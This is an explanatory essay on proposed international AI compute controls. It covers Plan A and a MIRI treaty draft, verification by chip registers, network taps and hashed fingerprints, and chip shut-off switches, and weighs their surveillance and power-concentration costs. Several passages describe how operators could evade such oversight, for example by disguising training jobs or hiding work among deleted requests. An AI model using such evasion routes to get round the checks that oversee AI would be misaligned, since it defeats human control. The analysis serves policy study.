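
All these times assume that the owner runs the machine for a full year and that the chips don't improve. If computing power per dollar also grew at the rate Alexander gives, someone with a fixed budget would wait about 4.7 years instead of 6.3 at k = 3.

Every value of k in the table comes from a published estimate. Barnett cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated that the compute needed for image recognition programs halved about every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, with wide uncertainty. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. Ho and different coauthors later got about 6 by combining scores from many tests. Scher has since argued, in a tentative analysis on the forum LessWrong, that the factor might be as high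 as 60.

The estimates differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Ho's 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Later estimates use test scores, which have also risen because developers have learned to improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to reason step by step. Scher measured how much less compute developers needed to match a result someone else had already achieved. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first, especially because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers. The data are also poor, since many companies don't publish how much compute they use, and a few unusually efficient models can change an estimate a great deal.

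Alexander says that the price of running AI falls by 98 percent a year, which would be a factor of 50. This isn't an estimate of k, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and because the price of running a model is weak evidence of how much compute a developer needs to train it.

Small machines may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones. If so, the rate measured at the largest companies would be too high for somebody with eight chips, and the years in the table would be too low, although nobody knows by how much.

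The capability the calculation starts from also matters. If today's best models are reasonably safe, it won't matter much that a gaming card could train an equally good one in 2036. Once a company trains a model that is too dangerous to be widely available, the table gives a rough idea of how long, from that point, a government could prevent others from making one by watching only large machines.

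### The argument that the limits must spread

Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause in AI development would do more good than harm, but he objects to a pause without a fixed end. He argues that sustaining one for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he admits this is uncertain.

Barnett starts with the human brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a computer could probably match its processing with about 10^15 FLOP per second, the peak speed of one H100. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood. Barnett infers that this much compute, the most the MIRI draft would allow, should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The finished model might run on a consumer device, since the brain uses only about 12 watts.

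On his figures, hardware controls alone would work for only a limited time. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of normal progress would cancel the increase. Algorithms improve mostly through small experiments and published papers, so stopping that progress would require worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

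The comparison with the brain shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not when anyone will build it. The figure of 10^24 also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn brain's design. Engineers might need much more compute to find an equally good design. The MIRI draft doesn't depend on the brain estimate, but its numbers also imply that the limit would eventually reach consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues note that at k = 3, the size of cluster that governments must monitor falls threefold every year. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, below one after three, and a single top gaming card after four.

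To show where this could lead, Barnett quotes from an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom asks what humanity should do if an invention gave almost anyone the means to destroy civilization. Punishing offenders afterward would be useless, so the state would have to stop every attempt in advance. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, software looks for suspicious behavior, and "freedom officers" can send the police. Such tags would be pointless as long as dangerous AI requires a data center that inspectors can find, and would become relevant only if a dangerous model needed no more equipment than an ordinary household owns.

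Barnett also doubts that politicians would let a pause end on time. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every reactor. An AI pause might be especially hard to lift because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, and because chips would keep improving, so capabilities might jump as soon as training resumed. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He also gives counterexamples, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists lifted quickly.

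### Can the limits stay on large machines?

Supporters of Plan A reply that ordinary devices are nowhere near powerful enough to train a leading model. Alexander cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He writes that the Chinese government could perhaps organize that many, but not in secret.

Training across many separate sites is also still fairly limited. Companies have worked on it for years because it would let them use chips in different places, but slow connections between sites hold them back. According to Alexander, the largest successful run of this kind reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips rather than home computers. Engineers may well exceed this figure, so a government shouldn't treat it as a fixed barrier.

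Plan A includes a fallback in case consumer hardware becomes powerful enough to matter. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have them redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. They could also do both and cap only the chips without the new design. Without an AI-driven economic boom, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s. He stresses that people would keep the phones and laptops they already own and wouldn't need a license for a new one, though they might pay a tax on it for a while.

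A temporary tax on laptops is far from a police state, but under the fallback the rules would no longer apply only to data centers, because governments would also decide what ordinary people's computers can do. The fallback might not work either, because graphics and AI training use much the same arithmetic. In 2021 Nvidia tried to make a gaming card worse at mining cryptocurrency, but the restriction failed within weeks, partly because Nvidia itself released software that removed it. Limiting AI training would probably be harder, since it involves a wider range of calculations.

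The estimate of 5 to 10 percent also depends on today's algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed to train an equally capable model would fall to around 0.1 percent in four years. Doubling the number of laptops would reduce the share much less. Plan A's protection against training on small machines therefore depends mainly on its attempt to control algorithms, which its supporters mention less often when they answer charges of surveillance.

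The AI Futures Project intends to slow algorithmic progress. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the group explained that the plan lets compute grow while "heavily limiting algorithmic progress" because algorithms spread to secret projects and compute doesn't. Limiting algorithms is hard to combine with the duty to publish them, because anyone can use an efficient method once a company publishes it. The group has also considered a version that would limit compute more and algorithms less, and thinks it might be easier to enforce. Under that version, governments would have less reason to interfere with research, but small machines would catch up sooner.

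How soon they catch up also depends on whether progress is steady. A defender of the plan argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden breakthroughs needing very little compute have been rare. The best-known leap, the transformer design behind today's language models, gives this some support. According to Scher and colleagues, it cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A similar leap now would shorten the wait from 6.3 years to about 4.5, which would be bad for a treaty but wouldn't immediately defeat it. Scher and colleagues worry more about a completely different kind of AI that needs little compute from the start, and we can't judge from the transformer how likely that is.

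### From hardware to speech

Scher and colleagues at MIRI largely accept the escalation argument. They write that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centers will no longer be enough. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They want to stop the improvement with a research ban. If the ban made progress ten times slower, for example, the wait of 6.3 years would become 63 years.

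The draft's research ban would keep people's laptops unregulated by restricting what researchers may investigate and share. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, tells them which topics are off limits, and punishes those who work on them. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow. American courts might not allow all of the ban, but its effect on freedom would be serious whatever they decided, because scientists need the right to discuss their results more than people need a ninth H100.

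Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that a ban would forbid. Interviewing them would intrude on far fewer lives than inspecting billions of computers. Someone who cares mainly about how many people the state watches could therefore reasonably prefer the research ban, though people who care more about what the state may forbid will probably find it worse than any of the hardware rules.

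Enforcing the ban might take more surveillance than that estimate suggests. The AI Futures Project describes a near-total pause, called Plan S, as its most promising alternative to Plan A. In that scenario, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, the reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects such a slowdown to require "fairly massive and intrusive" AI-assisted surveillance. The reviewer also thinks people would argue much more about what is off limits than they do with cloning. A biologist can usually tell whether an experiment involves cloning a human, but a method that speeds up weather forecasting might also speed up the training of a chatbot.

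More people could also become able to break the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even with strict controls, AI won't need enormous amounts of compute forever, because people could study existing language models and use what they learn to invent more efficient algorithms. Those models would stay in use under the MIRI draft and might become good enough to help with the research. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI development. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures".

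## What would governments be able to see?

Officials could enforce today's compute laws, and some of the stricter proposals, without seeing what people type to chatbots. A chip register or a cloud company's bills would show them who has computing power and roughly how much. Rules that treat training and inference differently, as Plan A and the MIRI draft both do, would require them to see more, because someone has to check what the chips are computing. Engineers have designed checks that would hide users' requests from inspectors, but these designs are mostly untested.

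| Method | What officials learn | What stays hidden | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners | Names, addresses, number of chips | Everything the chips do | Proposed, and easy to build |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip does | A US policy goal |
| Billing records and chip-hours | Who rented how many chips, and when | What the customer did with them | Cloud companies already hold the records |
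| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | The content of the jobs | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Classification of jobs | Training or inference, and how much | Customers' code and data | Probably feasible, though customers may find ways around it |
| Network taps that record fingerprints | Answers to agreed questions about a sample of traffic | Requests and models, if the checking facility is secure | Designs, with pilots still to come |
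| Readable requests | What people ask and what the AI answers | Very little | Many AI companies have this access now |

### Owners, locations and bills

Suppose a register showed that a company owned 100,000 H100s. An official could calculate that the company had enough chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, at 40 percent of peak speed, but could not tell whether it had done so. Disclosing this is hardly intrusive for a company of that size. A register of everyone with more than eight chips would be somewhat more sensitive, since some entries would be university groups or individuals.

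The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for "location verification features on advanced AI compute" to close gaps in export controls, Defense One (2025) reported. One way to verify location is to send a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, which is precise enough to tell Arizona from Shanghai. An AI chip sits in a rack, so its location, unlike a phone's, reveals nothing about anyone's movements.

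Cloud companies already hold more revealing records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers collect data on customers and their jobs for billing, marketing and improving their services. Every provider has at least its bills and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the bill shows 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below California's. A journalist who rents one chip for an evening also leaves a record, which shows the name and time but not the purpose.

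Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Providers would keep records, verify their customers' identities and the kind of job each is running, and in some cases refuse service. Biden's executive order asked for identity checks only on foreign customers. The researchers would extend these checks to domestic customers who use compute on the scale of the leading developers. By this they mean jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the journalist would be exempt.

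Their proposal also leaves out services that offer access to a finished model, such as chatbots, though they add in a footnote that the same capacities could help governments regulate those services too. The limits on this scheme are therefore mostly legal. A government that wanted small customers' records could lower the size of job that triggers a report, without providers needing new equipment.

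### Is it training or inference?

During training, thousands of chips usually exchange updates after every step and run at a steady load for weeks. During inference, small groups of chips work separately, and the load rises and falls with customer demand over the day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use these patterns to recognize a large training run without looking at the customer's data.

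Compute providers can try to classify a customer's job as training or inference (running a trained model), but customers might disguise their jobs, and making the classification hard to fool is still an open problem. The distinction is also getting blurrier, because developers now train models partly by having them answer huge numbers of practice questions, which looks a lot like inference. Providers also can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

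A domestic regulator might accept a cloud company's word about all this. The United States and China wouldn't accept it from each other's companies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, look for methods that would work even against a government determined to cheat. They limit themselves to jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

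- Security features built into AI chips would log traces of what each chip does, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps would intercept the data that chips send to one another, so that inspectors could compare it with what the operator declared.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, would estimate how much computing a data center did in total. If the declared jobs account for only 80 percent of it, the operator has some explaining to do.
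- Whistleblower programs would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies would gather evidence with spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

The three methods that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but these solutions on paper still have to become devices that can survive an attack by Chinese or American intelligence.

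The methods that are ready to use aren't necessarily the least intrusive. Better lie detectors might make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence gathering is even easier to abuse, since neither the companies nor their users can check what the agencies collect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. A government that rejected taps as too intrusive might rely more on its spies.

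### How a network tap could hide what it copies

A network tap can be as simple as a splitter on an optical fiber, which diverts some of the light to a second device. That device receives a copy of everything that passes through the fiber. Intelligence agencies eavesdrop in much the same way, so the effect on privacy depends on what happens to the copy.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on all the wires that carry information between a data center and the outside world. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out how such a check could work:

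1. The tap converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long message from its hash.
2. The inspectors receive the signed hashes. The operator of the data center keeps the readable data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching data into a secure facility, and can't substitute something more innocent because its hash would be different.
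4. Computers in the facility check the data, for instance by repeating the calculation, and give the inspectors only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on in advance.

If all this worked, inspectors might learn that the jobs in their sample were all inference on approved models, but they wouldn't see users' conversations, such as a request for advice about a divorce.

However, the design is awkward for users because the operator must store the readable data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, which is the opposite of zero data retention. Nobody can repeat a calculation if the provider has deleted the request that started it, so a government could hide forbidden work among the deleted requests. This probably helps explain why Plan A would limit how much computing can run with zero data retention.

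The secure facility might also leak. Plan A would repeat the sampled calculations on machines that the inspecting side trusts, so readable requests could pass through hardware that a foreign government had approved. Engineers can slow down any leak, but a limit that protects an AI company's model may not protect its customers' messages. If a hidden channel let out 1,000 bits per second, a spy would need about 250 years to steal a model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each, but less than half a minute to steal a private message of 500 words.

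A third difficulty is who decides what to check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes its design as a platform for many kinds of checks, including whether a data center runs only whitelisted models for "non-blacklisted uses". Most people would want the blacklist to include designing pathogens, but some governments would add organizing a strike. The design prevents each government from learning more than the other agreed to reveal, but it doesn't protect users if both governments want the same information about them.

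The equipment isn't ready, so nobody has to settle these questions this year. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, finds that taps at the edge of a data center are cheap and the most practical kind. Taps on the links between chips are harder, partly because splitting the light may leave the signal too weak. The note recommends demonstrations and pilots, beginning with data centers that only do inference. The Institute for Progress also wants a consortium to build a "fully verifiable data center".

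### Private AI services

Encryption protects a message to an ordinary chatbot on its way to the AI company, but the company's servers then process it in readable form. Some companies now go beyond promising to delete the message afterward. They process it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory is encrypted. In principle, even the server's owner can't read it there.

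Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes such a system for WhatsApp's AI features, designed so that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can view people's data during processing. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the part that summarizes messages and confirmed that the system doesn't keep user data afterward. It also found some unavoidable risk of traffic analysis, in which an observer could infer things about users from the size and timing of their encrypted messages.

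According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the provider of a private AI cloud can't read users' queries, and a subpoena can't force it to hand them over. That seems right for past queries, since the company doesn't have them. But a government could still forbid the service or order the company to change it. A treaty that relied on stored traffic would have much the same effect as a ban on these services, unless operators could prove mathematically that they had followed the rules without revealing the data. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this, but they still require a great deal of computation for large AI models.

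### If most of life runs on inference

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, calls the privacy risks of Plan A "actually quite bad". The plan would bring nearly all inference into known data centers, where optical taps would give governments physical access to it in readable form. The plan's designers also expect the whole economy to run on AI, with people using it to get business advice, design products and plan election campaigns. If both happen, a government could easily inspect almost anything that anybody does.

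1a3orn compares this to a proposal to give the government physical access to every file on your computer. He asks readers to name a similar historical scheme of universal oversight that they think was justified.

The usual answer is that Plan A includes zero data retention for consumers, but he calls the guarantees thin. Only a limited number of fairly weak AIs could run this way. The plan has elaborate mechanisms to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to make either respect zero data retention. He expects governments to drop it, since the rest of the plan works without it, and says the designers are merely hoping they will keep it.

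His objection concerns both the technology and the rules. He may be too pessimistic about the technology. If inspectors received only hashes of the copied traffic, they couldn't read the traffic itself. But a government that controlled a data center on its own soil could replace the equipment behind the taps. It could then read the most sensitive requests, and the other party to the treaty would have little reason to complain.

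On the rules, 1a3orn reports that Plan A sets three worldwide caps. The table compares them with today's total of around 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Treatment of requests | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of compute if all caps are full | Compared with today's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One two-hundredth |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 5 times as much |
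| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 5,000 times as much |

If the caps were reached, about 99.9 percent of the world's AI compute would have no such protection, and only one chip in a million would have full protection. "Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would delete some requests and keep others. One commenter guesses that a classifier, a program that sorts requests, would identify those about hazardous topics.

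The 99.9 percent figure applies to a distant future, because the caps add up to about 5,000 times today's compute. If the caps applied to today's chips, all inference could have at least partial protection. About half the compute would have no protection at 200 million H100-equivalents, and about 90 percent would have none at a billion. If governments kept the first two caps fixed, protection would shrink as AI became more important, which is roughly the opposite of what a user would want.

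A given share of compute can also handle a larger or smaller share of conversations, depending on the model. A small model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Running at 20 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could process about 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words, a day for each of the world's 8 billion people. That would cover much ordinary chatting, including most questions about health or marriage. It wouldn't be enough to give everyone a leading model, or an AI agent that spends all day writing software or running a company's accounts.

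So the caps might protect people's private lives better than the 99.9 percent figure suggests, but hardly protect their working lives. That won't reassure everyone, because work includes newspaper investigations and opposition parties' strategy, which would probably need better models than the fully private ones.

### Does this surveillance already exist?

Several people replied to 1a3orn that governments can already see much of this. One asked whether the US government couldn't, in theory, monitor every conversation with a closed model, or with an open-weight model running on Amazon's servers. Scott Alexander goes further in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, saying that companies already monitor all their users' conversations with chatbots and tell the government "if you say anything wrong".

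Alexander's evidence is a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. According to a report he quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence. The company's leaders decided against it because the posts didn't meet their standard of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm.

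The case supports half of Alexander's claim. OpenAI was clearly monitoring what at least some users wrote, and its staff could discuss it in detail. But the government learned nothing until after the attack, even though the posts were alarming enough to get the account banned. A system that reported anyone who said something wrong would have reported this user. Instead, a private company could read people's conversations and decide whether to call the police. Many people will find that disturbing too, but it lets the state see much less than direct access would.

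The political response pushed toward more reporting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to discuss their safety procedures and when they should pass harmful content to the police. After a massacre, it is hard for politicians to ask companies to read fewer of their users' conversations. Governments may therefore get regular access to troubling conversations even without compute rules, which supports Alexander's broader point that people who worry only about chip regulation are focused on the wrong thing.

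People can already use private AI services, or avoid this monitoring completely by running an open-weight model at home. So Alexander exaggerates when he calls Plan A the only way people will ever get rid of the monitoring, because of its zero data retention for consumers. Zero data retention might not end the monitoring either, because a company can scan a request while answering it, alert someone if necessary, and then delete it.

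In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one commenter says Plan A would be "a substantial escalation" from existing surveillance because it would give the US government hardware access to recorded conversations. Today the government can compel a company to disclose them if it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. It could lie about its reasons, but it would have to lie to someone outside the government.

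The commenter is right that the two kinds of access differ, even if officials behave equally well under both. When the government has to ask, a company's lawyers see each request, can count the requests, and may refuse. With built-in access, a search may take place without anyone outside the government knowing. Sorting through the results also used to take many clerks, but an AI can now read millions of conversations cheaply. The hash design would keep the company involved, because only the operator would have the readable data. It therefore matters a great deal whether a treaty requires that design or merely allows it.

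### Competition, open models and a larger private share

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives the group calls Plans B, C and D. Plan A would leave more companies and countries with advanced AI, and would let the public see how developers train and regulate it. He thinks this would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its power. He thinks only Plan S, the near-total pause, could plausibly be less frightening than Plan A in this respect.

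Another participant thought competition would help privacy in particular. If all companies had similar models, they would need another way to attract customers, and proving that they weren't spying would be an obvious one. European governments would want to use European AI for state secrets without being spied on by their neighbors, so they might set up joint audits that also benefited private customers.

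1a3orn doubted that Europe would offer foreigners the same secure service as its own officials, or that the EU, China or the United States values privacy enough to compete over it. He would rather rely on startups such as Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models. The other participant answered that companies would run the services under Plan A too, and that some might become about as trustworthy as Tinfoil is now. But a cap on zero data retention would limit competition, because once providers have used up the allowance, even a company with better privacy technology can't sell more of the service.

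Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would also leave startups like this with only older models to offer. The same participant accepted that this would be a real loss, but 1a3orn's comparison with encryption didn't fully persuade him that a private option is so valuable when the vast majority of people ignore it. The comparison is also imperfect. Messaging apps now encrypt billions of people's messages by default, but few people run their own AI models, so running one might still attract attention.

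Kokotajlo conceded that Plan A would "still work OK" if a much larger share of inference had zero data retention, and this may matter more than any of these arguments. If he is right, the caps that 1a3orn reports aren't essential, and negotiators could raise them considerably. Governments would then have less stored traffic to check, so they would have to rely more on other safeguards, such as limits on how much data chips can exchange, which would slow down training without anyone reading a request.

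Governments may not want to raise the caps. Another participant argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that concentrates power in the hands of whoever carries it out, and asked why China would agree to Plan A with zero data retention when it could have Plan A without it. The US government might also find the version without it convenient, and the people whose requests could be retained would have no part in the negotiations.

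## Who would gain power, and who would lose it?

Under Plan A, the leading AI companies would lose their secrets and much of their lead. Governments would gain inspectors, the power to issue permits and a say over research, and the United States and China would each be able to cripple the other's economy. The plan's designers think the public would still be better off, because the likely alternative is one company or government controlling superhuman AI. Critics expect governments to keep the new powers and drop the protections. The US government's conduct toward AI companies in 2026 gives the critics some support, at least where officials would have wide discretion.

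### Krier's objection and the AI Futures Project's reply

Séb Krier, who works on policy for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) at Google DeepMind, made nine objections to the AI Futures Project's Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the same group, quotes and answers each one. On power, Krier objects that the plan "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He agrees that commercial concentration is bad, but he thinks the state apparatus was behind more of history's horrors. In his view, the plan's designers see centralization only as something AI companies do, and their solution is to give control to someone else.

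Krier also says that Plan A's verification system is meant to detect countries that break the agreement, not to prevent abuse. An inspector checking whether China is training a forbidden model has no reason to report that an American official is reading a journalist's requests.

He would rather let societies adapt by trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as engineered pandemics. But he hasn't always treated the state as the only danger. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which he co-wrote, warns that AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with much stronger surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. The paper borrows this framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies survive in a narrow corridor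 between the two.

The AI Futures Project replies that private companies would keep developing AI under its proposal and each country would regulate its own companies, without a central planner or nationalization. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the reasoning behind this to 80,000 Hours. If AIs eventually run most of the economy and the military, whoever controls them will hold most of the power, and workers replaced by AI will lose their bargaining power. He argued that in a secret race, only a few companies would reach that point, and the leader would have a strong reason to crush its competitors before they caught up. If everyone has to go slower and publish their research, more companies and countries can stay close to the leader.

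Kokotajlo compares published research to the ingredient list on food. If outsiders can see how a company trains its AI, the company can't easily give the AI a hidden political bias, and a president can't secretly order that the AI stay loyal to him in a constitutional crisis.

Outsiders would see less than this suggests. One of the plan's designers conceded in the discussion of the reply that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit. An instruction to favor the president would be easy to spot in published code, but a bias spread through billions of training examples might not be. Another participant said he would rather audit today's models using their final weights than their code and data, but Plan A wouldn't publish the weights of new models. Krier also asks whether people who expect the Chinese public to see "what regulators are doing and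 why" know how the Chinese state works.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that transparency alone would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers for voters, limits on AI-driven persuasion and a dividend paid to every citizen, and he thinks the default path is much easier to abuse. His claim is more modest than the written reply, which implies that Plan A couldn't give the government any power it doesn't already have. But one of Plan A's designers accepted in the discussion that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real downside if they behave badly.

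How readers judge the exchange depends largely on how powerful they expect AI to become. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says in a post quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the critics' position makes total sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence could arrive by 2030. He doesn't know which is true. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the plan's proposals well-intentioned but "profoundly authoritarian", and says that evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control would change his mind.

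Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that roundup, replies to Naam that either somebody will steer AI or nobody will, and that only governments and private organizations could do it. He is right that refusing to choose doesn't avoid the problem. But people who accept government steering still have to decide which powers to grant, and Naam supports more transparency and independent audits.

### Who could switch the chips off?

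No one can shut down the world's advanced AI today. A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Plan A's shut-off mechanism would therefore create a new power.

The designers want the shut-off mechanism to remove the chips that countries add while AI is being slowed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the danger of slowing AI while chip production continues. Suppose that in 2029 a country is a year away from superintelligence and agrees to slow down. By 2033, Kokotajlo says, it might have so many more chips that it could reach superintelligence in a month if the agreement failed.

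American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. A chip that stopped receiving the messages would stop working. The plan to build new data centers abroad is a backup in case the software fails or someone hacks it.

In this version, Beijing holds the switch for American chips and Washington does not, so it would be of little use to an American president who wanted to silence an American newspaper. Scott Alexander describes a slightly different design, in which either country could stop any chip covered by the agreement. Each government could then remotely stop its own citizens' chips as well as its rival's, which is much worse for freedom at home and adds nothing to deterrence between the two countries.

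It also matters whether the switch is selective. Buterin likes that Plan A would let one of a few powers trigger a "global compute winter", because he thinks it is worse if those in charge can cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. The "continue" messages could work either way. If every chip needed its own message, China could withhold messages from a single American company, perhaps because its chatbot had criticized the Communist Party. If all American chips depended on the same message, China couldn't single anyone out, but a mistake or a successful cyberattack on the sender could stop all of those chips, including the ones running hospitals' AI.

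Kokotajlo wants the switch to do so much harm to the government using it that governments would turn to it only as a last resort, and never over something like a tariff. If China stopped America's chips, America would presumably stop China's. The loss would be large from the start and would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn points out that the two losses needn't be equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the chips would shrink the American economy by 30 percent, from 100 to 70, and China's by 10 percent, from 80 to 72. After a mutual shutdown both countries would be poorer, but China would have the larger economy, and a government that cared mostly about its rank might find that tempting. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the shutdown for no good reason.

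He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the danger would be harder to detect. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence that a rival is about to lose control of its AI would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Each side would therefore suspect that the other might use the switch for unrelated reasons, and a threat to use it could extract concessions without being carried out.

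Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate. 1a3orn argues that agreements are supposed to make bargaining more predictable than a contest of strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. He asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He suspects the gap is no accident, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

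Kokotajlo answered that his group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still considers the plan a significant improvement on having no agreement. 1a3orn may be too pessimistic about the two countries agreeing on a procedure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission to discuss complaints under their arms treaties, and neither could outvote the other. On the other hand, a powerful country can disable a dispute procedure that it helped to design. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which hasn't been able to hear cases since December 2019.

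A few smaller countries could gain from the arrangement. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask for part ownership of the data centers it hosts or the right to see what happens in them. Most countries would have nothing similar to offer, and their access to AI would depend on two foreign governments maintaining relations with each other.

### Could governments keep the controls and drop the protections?

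A commenter called Thane made the most general argument against Plan A in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay. He argued that any plan that spreads power has a similar version that concentrates power in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that they will choose that version. His example is Plan A without zero data retention. China has a reason to want limits on American AI, but no reason to insist that Americans' conversations stay private.

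The argument depends on the implementers being able to remove a protection without damaging the parts of the plan they want. Under Plan A, they could do this with only some of the protections. Each government needs access to the other's research to check for cheating, so neither would readily give up that access. But they could show their research to each other without showing it to the public.

The AI Futures Project has already described such alternatives in a supplement, the *ai 2040 transparency plan*. It compares total publication with "filtered transparency", in which some information would be redacted, and with a system that keeps algorithms secure. Under the last, public debate about whether an AI is safe would not be well informed. One of the designers also wrote that total transparency is not a "load bearing" part of Plan A, and Kokotajlo said much the same about the limits on zero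 data retention. This flexibility makes the plan easier to negotiate, but governments could also leave out the public's protections and still have a working agreement. The protections that are hard to remove are mostly those the United States and China need against each other.

Kokotajlo had already told 1a3orn that the risk of governments dropping the protections counts against the other plans too, and had asked whether 1a3orn had any proposal for stopping governments from becoming authoritarian. Kokotajlo is right that nothing guarantees privacy or competition if the race continues. A government that took over the leading AI project in an emergency could easily end both. Thane, replying to Kokotajlo, doesn't defend the alternatives either, since he thinks only Plan S, the near-total pause, could avoid concentrating power.

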